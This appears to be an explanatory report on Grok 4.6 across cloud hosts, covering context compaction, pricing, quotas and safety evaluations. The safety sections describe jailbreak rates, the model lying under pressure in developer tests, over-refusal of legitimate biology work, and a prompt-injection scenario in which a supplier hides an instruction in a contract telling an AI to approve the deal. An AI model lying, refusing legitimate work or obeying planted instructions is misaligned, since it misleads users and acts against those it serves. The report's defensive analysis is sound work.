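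The instructions for writing the summary made a large difference. To improve them, Min and colleagues restarted agents from the same point with different summaries, counted the rejected and repeated actions, and had a model rewrite the instructions based on which summaries worked better. The new instructions raised the success rate of a second model, Kimi K2.7-Code, from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history. At least on these tasks, a good summary can replace the full history with very little loss.

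Foundry's window is about fifty times as large as a 4,096-token limit, so an agent using Grok there would compact far less often. Errors can still build up over a long job because each new summary partly summarizes the previous one, as *RECAP* (2026) describes. If an agent guesses that a test failed because of a network fault and the guess gets into the summary, later steps may treat it as fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry in a new summary and deleting any that came from neither a tool's output nor the agent's existing memory.

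An agent with a larger window compacts its history less often. Suppose a job takes 300 steps of 5,000 tokens each, and the summary and recent steps kept after each compaction total 20,000 tokens. An agent that compacts only when its window is full would do so eight times with a 200,000-token window and three times with a 500,000-token window.

OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid repeated summaries, which could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With this feature, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows for anything the notes leave out. Developers who use Grok on Foundry could build something similar by saving every tool result to a file and giving the agent a way to search those files. The agent would still have to detect that something was missing before it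 searched.

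## Prices and quotas on Azure, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Google

Microsoft launched Grok 4.6 on Foundry at $2.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, according to the price table in the announcement that Argon Systems reposted. Cached input, text Azure has already processed for an earlier request, costs $0.50 per million tokens.

Ordinary document work is cheap at these rates. If the manufacturer sends a 20,000-token supplier contract and Grok uses 5,000 tokens to reason and answer, the check costs 7 cents. Checking 300 contracts a month costs $21. Prices matter more for very long prompts and for agents that resend the same history dozens of times.

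The announcement is the best public evidence of the price, because Microsoft's price page for Grok models still did not list Grok 4.6 on 1 September. Microsoft says on that page that the price a customer pays can depend on its agreement with Microsoft, the purchase date and the exchange rate.

Grok has become much cheaper on Azure in a year. Grok 4 cost $5.50 for input and $27.50 for output in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. Grok 4.3 is cheaper than Grok 4.6, though. Google Cloud charges $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output for Grok 4.3, so customers who upgrade to Grok 4.6 there pay 60% more for input and 2.4 times as much for output.

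### The price step at 200,000 tokens

On its own API, SpaceXAI charges the same rates as Microsoft until a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. Then every rate doubles, to $4.00 for input, $12.00 for output and $1.00 for cached input. The higher rates apply to the whole request, not just to the tokens past the threshold. With 5,000 output tokens and no caching, the costs are:

| Prompt tokens | Input | Output | Total |
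|---|---|---|---|
| 199,000 | $0.398 | $0.030 | $0.43 |
| 200,000 | $0.800 | $0.060 | $0.86 |
| 310,000 | $1.240 | $0.060 | $1.30 |

Crossing the threshold doubles the cost of a request, so a customer with a 205,000-token prompt could halve the bill by cutting a few pages to get below it.

Once an agent's history passes 200,000 tokens, every later call costs double, so developers have a reason to summarize the history before then. An agent that does this on SpaceXAI's API has about as much usable context as one on Foundry.

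Microsoft's price table has no higher rate for long prompts. This is consistent with a 200,000-token window, which would be too small for any prompt to trigger such a rate, but two facts weaken that inference. AWS also lists a single set of rates for Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models, even though the window there is 500,000 tokens. And *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), SpaceXAI's announcement of the model on Google's cloud, gives only the lower rates and leaves out the higher ones, which are double for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

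The software company with a 300,000-token repository would pay less on Foundry than on SpaceXAI's API, despite Foundry's smaller window. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, one request on SpaceXAI's API costs $1.30 (last row of the table). Splitting the code into two requests on Foundry costs about $0.70, plus a few cents for a third request to connect the results. Amazon would process everything in one request for about $0.65, if it really has no higher price tier.

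### What caching saves in an agent run

Suppose an agent calls Grok 4.6 on Foundry 100 times, and its prompt grows evenly from 20,000 to 180,000 tokens. The average prompt is 100,000 tokens, so the agent sends 10 million input tokens, which cost $20 without caching.

With caching, each call can reuse the whole of the previous prompt. Only 180,000 tokens are ever new: the 20,000 in the first prompt and the 160,000 added later. The input then costs

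9,820,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 + 180,000 × $2.00 / 1,000,000 = $4.91 + $0.36 = $5.27.

If each call also produces 1,000 output tokens, the output adds $0.60 either way. Caching cuts the total from $20.60 to $5.87.

That is the best case. Any change near the top of the prompt makes everything after it full price. Besides a date or time at the beginning, common causes are:

- an edit to the standing instructions
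- a tool that the software adds or removes during the run, since tool descriptions usually come before the conversation
- files that the software lists in a different order each time.

A cache can also fail when the text hasn't changed. Hosts delete caches to free memory, so if an agent waits an hour for someone's approval, its next call may cost full price. SpaceXAI's price list gives no storage time for Grok. For comparison, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists storage times of five minutes and one hour for Anthropic's Claude models. Under Global Standard, Azure might also send a request to a data center that doesn't have the cache.

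A single miss in the middle of the run adds about 15 cents. Misses on every call bring the bill back to $20.

The discount for cached input affects how an agent should shorten its history. Summarizing breaks the cache once, but a new 20,000-token prompt costs only 4 cents at full price. Deleting the oldest step before every call costs much more, because it changes the start of the history and breaks the cache each time. With a 180,000-token prompt, input would then cost up to 36 cents per call instead of about 9.

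### Four ways to buy the model

The main differences between SpaceXAI and the three big clouds are in the limits. Prices are per million tokens.

| | SpaceXAI's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available from (2026) | 12 August | 18 August | 21 August | 26 August |
| Context window | 500,000 | 500,000 | 524,288 | 200,000 |
| Input | $2.00 | $2.00 or $2.20 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
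| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.50 or $0.55 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Output | $6.00 | $6.00 or $6.60 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Long prompts | Double from 200,000 | No higher rate listed | Double above 200,000 | No higher rate listed |
| Status | Released | Active | Generally available | Preview |
| Quota per minute | 50 million tokens | Varies by account | 188,000 input tokens | Probably 400,000 tokens |

Amazon's higher prices are for customers who want their requests to stay in the United States. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes a cheaper global option, which sends requests to any commercial region where the model is available. Customers in Frankfurt, Paris or Tokyo can use only the global option. None of the four services advertises a way to process Grok 4.6 requests only within the European Union.

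Amazon is also the only one of the four to list different prices for urgent and non-urgent work. Its Priority tier processes requests faster and costs 75% more than the standard rate. Its Flex tier, for work that can wait, costs half the standard rate. The manufacturer could check its 300 contracts overnight on Flex for about $10.50, but so small a saving hardly justifies setting up a second cloud account.

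A company comparing bills from different hosts should set the same reasoning effort on each. Amazon defaults to low effort, and medium costs about three times as much per task, so a host with a higher default could look more expensive for that reason alone.

The sources disagree on two details of Google's offer. SpaceXAI's announcement first listed cached input at $0.30, as Tech Dev Notes' *Grok 4.6 on Vertex AI* (2026) recorded that day. SpaceXAI later changed the figure to $0.50, which matches Google's price list. Google Cloud's model page lists Grok 4.6 as generally available since 21 August, but Google's list of partner models still labeled it a preview on 4 September. The model page is more specific and probably correct.

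### How much customers can send per minute

Each host also sets a quota of requests or tokens per minute. Microsoft notes that changing a deployment's quota doesn't change its maximum prompt length.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a quota specifically for Grok 4.6. In June, its documentation listed default limits for Grok 3 of 400,000 tokens per minute, 1,000 requests per minute and 300 simultaneous requests. The same limits applied to the "rest of models", which would include Grok 4.6 unless Microsoft made an exception.

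A quota of 400,000 tokens per minute is enough for two very long prompts each minute. If cached tokens count toward it, the 100-call agent run would take at least 25 minutes, and near the end the agent could make only about two calls per minute. Two such agents running at once would often have to wait. The limit of 1,000 requests per minute matters only when prompts average under 400 tokens.

When a customer exceeds the quota, Azure returns a 429 error ("too many requests"). The response can include a waiting time, and the customer's software should pause before retrying. Customers can ask for a higher quota, but Microsoft gives priority to those who already use most of their current quota. A company planning a large launch may therefore struggle to get extra quota in advance.

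Customers may be able to get more quota by creating deployments in several regions, because Microsoft has traditionally counted usage separately in each one. But in May it began moving to a single quota per subscription, shared across regions. The change first covered only two speech models, and Microsoft planned to extend it to new releases, which could include Grok 4.6.

SpaceXAI's limits are far higher, at 150 requests per second and 50 million tokens per minute. The token limit is 125 times Microsoft's usual quota and enough for 100 prompts of 500,000 tokens every minute. AWS gives no quota on its page for the model and says an account's default quota can depend on its region and payment history.

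#### Google's quota and its large window

Google advertises the largest context window of the four, at 524,288 tokens, but its default quota may prevent customers from using most of it. Its model page lists 13 requests, 188,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens per minute. The input quota is 36% of the window.

A single 300,000-token prompt would probably fail under that quota, however long the customer waited before sending it. When a customer tries to use more of a resource than a Google Cloud quota allows, the system usually blocks access and the task fails. Google doesn't say how it applies this general rule to one oversized Grok request, so a customer would have to test it. A rejected prompt should cost nothing, since Google charges only for successful requests.

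Grok 4.20 has the same mismatch. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists a window of 2 million tokens and a quota of 540,000 input tokens per minute. Google probably sets the two numbers separately and expects customers with very long prompts to request a higher quota. Switching between the global and US endpoints doesn't raise the limit, because they share one quota, according to Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.

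If Google does block oversized requests, the longest prompt a customer with the default quota can send is slightly shorter on Google than on Foundry, and too short to trigger the doubled prices. The quota would also slow the agent run, which would take at least 53 minutes if cached tokens count toward the quota.

### Prices of rival models

Caching removes much of Grok 4.6's price advantage over the leading models. The table shows the cost of the same 100-call run on several models, with 1,000 output tokens per call. The Claude prices are Google Cloud's standard global rates, and the Gemini prices are from Google's price list as of late November. Claude Opus 5 is also in Foundry's catalog, where its price may differ.

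| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $20.60 | $5.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $31.50 | $5.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $52.50 | $8.54 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $31.50 | $3.51 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $42.00 | $4.68 |

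Grok is the cheapest model in the table without caching and the second most expensive with it. SpaceXAI discounts cached input by 75%, compared with 90% for Anthropic's models and 95% for Google's. Almost all the input in a long agent run is cached, so this discount matters more than the headline price.

The Claude totals include a fee for storing new text, which is 25% above the normal input price for five minutes of storage. The price lists for Grok include no such fee. Google will introduce one for Gemini 4 Neon on 12 January 2027, adding about 14 cents to the run.

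The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of calls and tokens, which is rarely true. Grok 4.6 used far fewer turns than Opus 5 on office projects, so it could still be much cheaper for that work. GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Foundry, was cheaper than Grok per task despite its higher price per token. A company choosing between models should compare the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts.

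Price is also a weaker reason to choose Grok 4.6 than it was in August. Gemini 4 Carbon costs less in the cached run and is a much stronger model. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.7 for the same price, so customers of its own API have little reason to stay with Grok 4.6.

### What Foundry added to Grok's reach

Grok 4.6 was already easy to get when it reached Foundry. SpaceXAI launched it on its own API and through OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare. Amazon's version was also generally available by then, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

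The comparison site ModelCompare now lists 36 providers of Grok 4.6, including Oracle. There are fewer separate hosts than that, because many of the providers are resellers that pass requests to another host and some are listed more than once. Most charge $2.00 and $6.00. The site lists a 200,000-token window for Azure, but it may have copied that figure from Microsoft.

Foundry therefore mainly helped companies that already used Azure and would rather not approve a new supplier. A company free to choose any host could get a larger context window from Amazon at the same price, and Amazon's version was not in preview.

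Microsoft and SpaceXAI don't seem to have published customer numbers, token volumes or revenue for any version of Grok on Foundry, so there is no good evidence of how many customers use it. In February, Moneypenny wrote on Microsoft's blog that "customer interest and usage have continued to build" since Grok 4 arrived, but gave no figures. Microsoft keeps adding new versions, which suggests some demand, though it may be doing so just to keep the catalog complete.

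## Safety tests of Grok and the safeguards on Azure

Microsoft has rated several versions of Grok as less safe than the other models it sells on Foundry, but it has published no such rating for Grok 4.6. The evidence on Grok 4.6 comes from SpaceXAI's own tests and from LatchBio, a biology software company. Neither company reports testing the copy that runs on Azure.

### Microsoft's findings on earlier versions

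Microsoft became cautious about Grok in the summer of 2025. It had hurried to get Grok 3 onto Azure in time for its developer conference that May. In July, days before xAI introduced Grok 4, the Grok chatbot made a series of pro-Hitler posts on X. The posts caused considerable concern inside Microsoft, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The company spent July red teaming Grok 4, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. One source called some of the first reports "very ugly", and Microsoft prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of a general launch.

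That description comes from an anonymous source and covers only early results. When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to everyone in September, it wrote that it had worked with xAI on safety over the previous month and had run a suite of tests on the model. It still warned customers that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model".

On the model's catalog card, Microsoft reports that it found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other Direct from Azure models it had evaluated, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. (A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards.) Microsoft adds that Grok 4 may be more inclined than other models to produce explicit content. Its card *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* (May 2026) contains almost the same assessment.

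On newer cards, Microsoft uses the words "less safe". As of 3 June, Microsoft listed hateful, sexual and violent content, and content that glorifies self-harm, as harms for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. It also reported "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. Microsoft's cards for Grok 4.3 and *grok-code-fast-1*, a small coding model, give the same verdict. The change from "less aligned" to "less safe" doesn't necessarily mean that the results got worse, because cards with either wording describe more harmful content and weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

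The May version of Microsoft's card for Grok 4.20, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), repeats the Grok 4.1 warning and still names Grok 4.1 as the model Microsoft evaluated. Someone probably copied the text, so this version doesn't show how Grok 4.20 itself performed.

| Model | Date of card | Microsoft's verdict | System message and content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 May 2026 | None | No instruction from Microsoft |
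| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 14 May 2026 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.20 | May 2026 | Copied from Grok 4.1 | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 3 June 2026 | "Less safe" | Required |
| Grok 4 | 10 June 2026 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 August 2026 | None | No instruction from Microsoft |
| Grok 4.3 | 21 September 2026 | "Less safe" | Required |
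| Grok Code Fast 1 | 24 November 2026 | "Less safe" | Required |

The last column shows a more important change. On the older cards, Microsoft recommended that customers write safety instructions for the model and use Azure's content filter. On the newer ones, it requires both and warns that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It tells customers to run their own evaluations and add other protections before putting the model into a finished product. Microsoft doesn't explain on the cards how it would check that a customer has written the instructions.

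All these verdicts are relative, and a model can be less safe than its rivals and still refuse most harmful requests. Microsoft doesn't say in the text of the cards how large the gap is, but it refers customers to a benchmark tab and a chart in Foundry.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

Suppose the manufacturer that checks supplier contracts also lets its employees ask Grok questions, and an employee asks it for an insulting message about a colleague's religion.

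Grok's own training might not stop it from writing an insult. SpaceXAI trains the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes, and an insult is far from severe harm. The training uses supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It is part of the model, so it also works on Azure. Jailbreaks are possible because training gives the model tendencies rather than fixed rules.

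SpaceXAI also screens requests with filters for a few classes of severe harm, including child sexual abuse material, self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. It runs these filters only "on some deployment surfaces", and its model card doesn't list Foundry among them. Since Microsoft runs Grok separately, the filters probably don't protect Azure customers unless Microsoft has installed a copy.

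#### Written instructions

The system message contains the customer's standing instructions to the model. The manufacturer could tell Grok to answer only questions about company policy and to decline anything abusive. This is the easiest way to deal with risks specific to one business. A law firm, for example, could tell Grok never to predict the outcome of a case. However, the model receives these instructions as text, like the rest of the prompt, and may not follow them. In a post on controls for agents, Microsoft quotes a partner who calls system prompts "advisory".

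With Grok 4.1, Microsoft added its own safety instructions. Moneypenny described them in February as a "system-applied safety prompt that cannot be disabled" and wrote that customers should not try to get around them. The prompt helps when a customer writes no safety instructions or deletes them by mistake. But a jailbreak that gets Grok to ignore the customer's system message may get it to ignore Microsoft's too.

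It isn't clear whether Azure adds such a prompt to Grok 4.6. Microsoft's announcement and its card for the model don't mention one. The June card for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't either, even though Moneypenny's post covered both versions. Microsoft may have removed the prompt or just stopped advertising it.

#### Azure AI Content Safety

Azure's content filter works separately from Grok, so it can block an insulting message even if Grok writes it. The filter is a set of smaller models that classify the prompt and the answer. It rates text from 0 to 7 in each of Microsoft's four categories of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For hate, level 4 covers direct insults and slurs against a group, and level 5 covers dehumanizing language.

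Azure applies a default set of filters, called a guardrail, to every text model that Microsoft sells directly. Only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn off the four categories of filter. A guardrail can also check for jailbreak attempts, instructions hidden in documents, and copyrighted text and code. A check for personal data is available in preview.

Microsoft's documentation appears to label the settings backwards. Microsoft calls "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, but it describes "Low" as flagging everything of low severity and above, and "High" as flagging only the most severe content. If the descriptions of what gets flagged are right, an administrator who picks "High" to be safe would get the weakest protection.

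Even with the right settings, the filter has large gaps. None of the four categories covers biology, chemistry or hacking. The violence category includes descriptions of weapons, so the filter may catch a crude question about making one, but it may miss a dangerous request in ordinary laboratory language because nothing in it is violent. It may also miss working code for a cyberattack, which can look like any other code.

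According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, an older document on the filter, the filter can misjudge words whose meaning depends on context and may miss harmful content in languages that Microsoft hasn't trained or tested it on. At that time it supported eight languages, which did not include Russian or Arabic. The filter's separate API accepted only 1,000 characters per call and was more accurate on shorter texts. A 200,000-token English prompt is roughly 800,000 characters, so it would have needed about 800 calls. The version built into Foundry may handle long prompts differently, but it could still be less accurate on them than on short messages.

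The filter also does little about the mistakes that are most likely to hurt the manufacturer. If Grok overlooks a clause that lets a supplier double its prices, Azure delivers the answer as usual because it contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm. Microsoft's groundedness detection checks whether answers match their source documents, but it is still in preview.

### No verdict on Grok 4.6

Microsoft's card for Grok 4.6, dated 29 August, three days after launch, listed uses to avoid but no safety findings or required safeguards. This could mean that Grok 4.6 did well in Microsoft's tests, that the tests weren't finished, or that nobody had filled in that part of the card yet. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a safety verdict since.

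Microsoft's cards for Grok 4.3 and Grok Code Fast 1 still had such warnings in September and late November respectively, so the omission looks specific to Grok 4.6, which is slightly encouraging. But an earlier card also lacked a verdict. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) describes only the developer's safety tests, although Microsoft called the closely related Grok 4 "less aligned".

Blog posts are an even worse guide. Moneypenny's April post announcing Grok 4.20 contained no safety warning, only a general remark that customers can apply their own safety and content policies. The lack of a warning in the Grok 4.6 announcement is therefore no evidence that the model is safer.

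Until Microsoft publishes better information, it is sensible to treat Grok 4.6 like Grok 4.3 by keeping the content filter on, writing a system message, and testing the finished application. Foundry has a tool for such tests. According to Microsoft, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o sends hostile requests to the customer's application, and a second copy labels the answers by risk, from "Very low" to "High". The tool is convenient, but GPT-4o is an old model, so human attackers may well find problems that the tool misses.

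### SpaceXAI's own tests

SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 generally refuses harmful requests more reliably than Grok 4.5, and its model card mostly supports this. The table shows how often each model failed, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests, in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Gave in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gave in to StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
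| Gave in to jailbreaks over long conversations | Not reported | 1.0% |
| Helped with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Handled self-harm conversations badly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lied under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Accepted a user's wrong answer | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Both models also refused every request in a test on child sexual abuse material.

Most of the rates are low, but Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on four of the eight tests. It failed StrongREJECT more than two and a half times as often and lied nearly three times as often. A model fails the self-harm test if it helps with self-harm, refuses without telling the user where to get help, or doesn't recognize a crisis. The result of that test matters to companies building chatbots for the public, because the filter on Azure can block text about self-harm but can't supply the supportive answer the model should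 have given.

Jailbreak scores also depend heavily on which attacks are used. Against the same model, 0.04% of the attacks in one set succeeded, compared with 3.9% in another, a rate nearly a hundred times as high. SpaceXAI assembled the first set from published jailbreaks and ones its staff had found. A developer can train a model against attacks it already knows, so a very low score on them doesn't predict how the model will handle new ones. Outside studies give some reason for concern. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked the safeguards of Grok 4.5, the previous version, as the weakest of four leading models.

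SpaceXAI ran the refusal and jailbreak tests with the safeguards of its own service. If some of the refusals came from filters that don't run on Azure, Grok would refuse less often there. Microsoft's filter might make up for this in some categories, such as self-harm, but it has no equivalent for weapons research or hacking.

The company also revised the model card on 17 August, five days after the launch, to correct figures for several tests, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. Copies saved before then contain the uncorrected figures.

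#### Hacking and biology

SpaceXAI compared how Grok 4.6 and its rivals respond to hacking requests with each company's standard safeguards. Grok helped with 6.9% of requests that were harmful or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok refused none of the harmless requests. This is a good result, but SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so a rival that deliberately helps security professionals with dual-use work would look worse than it is.

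SpaceXAI also tested Grok with its safeguards off, to measure what it could do for an attacker who got past them. The company found that most of the improvement over Grok 4.5 was in defense. The score on a test of fixing security flaws rose from 49.4% to 58.7%, while the score for reproducing and exploiting known flaws rose only from 79.0% to 79.7%. Grok improved more at attacking web applications, from 35.2% to 39.8%. Outside evaluators, whom SpaceXAI doesn't name, confirmed the results of its cyber tests.

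In two internal tests on biology and chemistry, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request, up from 97.9% and 96.7%. The tests also include harmless requests, but SpaceXAI reports only the refusal rate for the dangerous ones, so a model that refused everything would get the same score. On a separate set of the most sensitive dual-use biology questions, Grok refused 90.7%, up from 83.3%. The questioners in this set have no bad intent, so some of the refusals may have turned away legitimate researchers.

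With the safeguards off, Grok's score on troubleshooting virology experiments rose from 65.5% to 67.4%. SpaceXAI says Grok remains below the danger thresholds in its safety framework and would give limited help to someone who already has training. The company doesn't state the thresholds in the model card, so readers can't tell how close Grok is to them.

### LatchBio's biology tests

LatchBio's study measures both refusals of dangerous work and help with legitimate work, while SpaceXAI's refusal figures don't cover both. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in July. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine analyses from published research. The other 46, the red-team tasks, look like ordinary research but hide a danger, usually in an attached data file.

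In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that the protein is a toxin. In a routine task, the user asks for 20 peptides (short chains of amino acids) designed to bind to a toxin in cobra venom, which resembles work on antivenoms. A filter that blocks requests containing the word "toxin" would stop the second request but not the first.

Wintermute and colleagues found that most systems made roughly this mistake. They tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, with three attempts at each task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks (correlation 0.91).

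Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could examine the files. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The study included Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20, but not Grok 4.6, which did not exist yet.

LatchBio later ran the same test on Grok 4.6 and found that Grok did better overall than any other model LatchBio had tested. SpaceXAI published *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) on 1 September, the same day as LatchBio's analysis. *Biosecurity at the frontier* reports that Grok refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model above 50% on both.

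LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, which for a refusal rate *r* and a completion rate *c* is

2*rc* / (*r* + *c*).

A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100% and a completion rate of zero, so its score is zero. The same goes for a model that never refuses. Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1% across harnesses. (The formula gives 61.9% for the rounded averages, because LatchBio also weights the results by the number of attempts.)

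Grok therefore missed about four in ten hidden dangers and failed to complete more than a third of the legitimate tasks. SpaceXAI also wrote that Grok refuses dangerous requests "more reliably than any other frontier system tested". That is doubtful if only refusals are counted, because one of the combinations with a Claude Opus model in the July study refused 62% of the red-team tasks. The Opus models also refused more routine work than the other models did, so Grok's advantage is in distinguishing dangerous tasks from routine ones.

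#### Refusals by the model itself

With every harness LatchBio used, nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model rather than from a filter. Grok checked files against the user's stated purpose. In one case it detected that a harmless cover story didn't match the attached file, and in another it identified a virus in a mislabeled file. Its responses also depended on what an experiment would produce. It helped with work to neutralize a toxin but declined to redesign one.

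This is good news for Foundry customers because the model keeps its built-in safeguards when Microsoft runs it on Azure, without any filter from SpaceXAI's service. Azure's filter has no biology category, so those safeguards would provide most of a customer's protection in that area.

The result may depend on the version of the model, though. LatchBio found the latest available version significantly better than the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier, so SpaceXAI must have changed the model or its safeguards after the first release without changing the name. Microsoft's card of 29 August lists "Version: 1", but neither company has said whether that is the version that did well or an earlier one.

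#### How independent the study is

SpaceXAI calls LatchBio's analysis independent, and neither company mentions any payment. LatchBio isn't among the evaluation partners that SpaceXAI thanks in its model card. But SpaceXAI published its own article on the results the same day and described Grok's reasoning in the tests, so the two companies were clearly in contact.

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio's summary of the July study, criticizes "refusal-first" behavior for disrupting legitimate research. LatchBio has biologists as customers, so it has good reason to want models that refuse less. That probably influenced the decision to count routine work as half the score, but it doesn't explain why Grok caught more hidden dangers than most rivals.

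Other researchers can't easily check the results. LatchBio has published only two of the 107 tasks and restricts access to the rest, because the full set could help people who want to hide dangerous work.

### Why the two sets of findings can both be true

Microsoft found Grok less safe than other models, while LatchBio found it the best model it had tested, but the two companies tested different versions. Microsoft has published findings only up to Grok 4.3, and SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 is substantially better on biosecurity than both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

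They also tested different harms, with Microsoft looking at hateful, sexual and violent content and self-harm, and LatchBio only at biology. A model can be good at recognizing a dangerous protein and still write a racist joke. Recognizing the protein takes scientific knowledge and careful reading, which improve as a model becomes more capable, while refusing to write the joke depends mostly on what the developer has trained the model to refuse.

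In LatchBio's tests, the user hides the danger and the model has to detect it. Jailbreaks are a different problem because the model may already recognize that the request is harmful, and the attacker tries to get it to answer anyway. Grok's skill at reading data files helps it detect hidden dangers but doesn't necessarily help it resist jailbreaks.

A biotech company could reasonably take LatchBio's results as a reason to try Grok 4.6, but they are of little use to a company that wants to run a chatbot for teenagers. That company would need results from tests like Microsoft's, and nobody seems to have published any for Grok 4.6.

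### What a filter can't check in an agent's work

Microsoft and SpaceXAI both advertise Grok 4.6 for long-running agents, whose mistakes are often actions rather than words. For example, a purchasing agent might pay the wrong supplier or delete a folder of contracts. The commands for these actions contain no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so a filter for those categories would probably not block them.

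Agents also read text that neither the customer nor Microsoft wrote. A dishonest supplier could add an instruction to a contract for any AI reading it to approve the deal. Such attacks, called prompt injection, work when a model treats part of a document as an instruction to follow. Foundry can check for them under the name "indirect attacks". SpaceXAI reports no test of prompt injection in its Grok 4.6 model card, though it reported on this risk for earlier models. The card for Grok 4 Fast mentions tests of hijacking and of harmful tasks for agents.

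#### Which steps Azure checks

Azure's guardrails can check an agent's work at four points: the user's request, the agent's calls to tools, the results those tools return, and the final answer. For a model on its own, Microsoft offers checks only on the request and the final answer. The checks on tool calls and results are in preview and work only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, so a company that runs Grok in its own agent software doesn't get them.

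Even in the Agent Service, customers have to set up these two checks themselves. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces its model's guardrail. If the manufacturer sets strict rules for its Grok deployment and then gives the agent a looser guardrail, only the looser one applies. An agent without its own guardrail uses the model's.

Microsoft gives conflicting information about whether "spotlighting" works for agents. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. In its setup guide, Microsoft says that Foundry turns on spotlighting for agents that call external tools. But in its overview of guardrails, Microsoft lists spotlighting as unavailable for agents and says that adding it has no effect. Customers would need to test it before relying on it.

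A newer check called task adherence is better suited to agents. It compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request and flags the ones that don't fit. If the user asked for a summary of a contract and the agent tries to send an email, the check should flag that call. It is also in preview, and it can't catch a mistake when the user's request was vague enough to allow it.

#### Small risks over many steps

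A long run gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step has a probability *p* of a harmful mistake, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each step carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a harmful mistake, independent of the other steps, a 300-step job would have about a 26% chance of at least one. The real figure for Grok 4.6 is unknown, and mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong assumption can cause several. SpaceXAI's refusal rates measure how the model answers people with bad intentions, so they don't show how often it makes a harmful mistake on an ordinary job.

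An agent can also lose some of the customer's instructions during a long run. If a manager tells the agent halfway through a job not to contact a certain supplier, and the software later summarizes the history, the summary may omit that instruction. The agent could then email the supplier without violating anything in its prompt. Rules that must hold for the whole job belong in the system message, which the software should resend in full with every request.

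The most reliable protection is to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. The manufacturer could give the agent read-only access to contracts and set the payment system to block any transfer that an employee hasn't approved. A jailbreak or hidden instruction might still change Grok's output, but an unapproved transfer would not go through.

In a product page from August, Microsoft describes agent controls that compare inputs, outputs and tool calls with the customer's rules while the agent is running, including for agents outside Foundry. Such rules can stop a payment above a certain amount but can't detect that a payment within the limit is going to the wrong company, so someone still has to check the agent's work.
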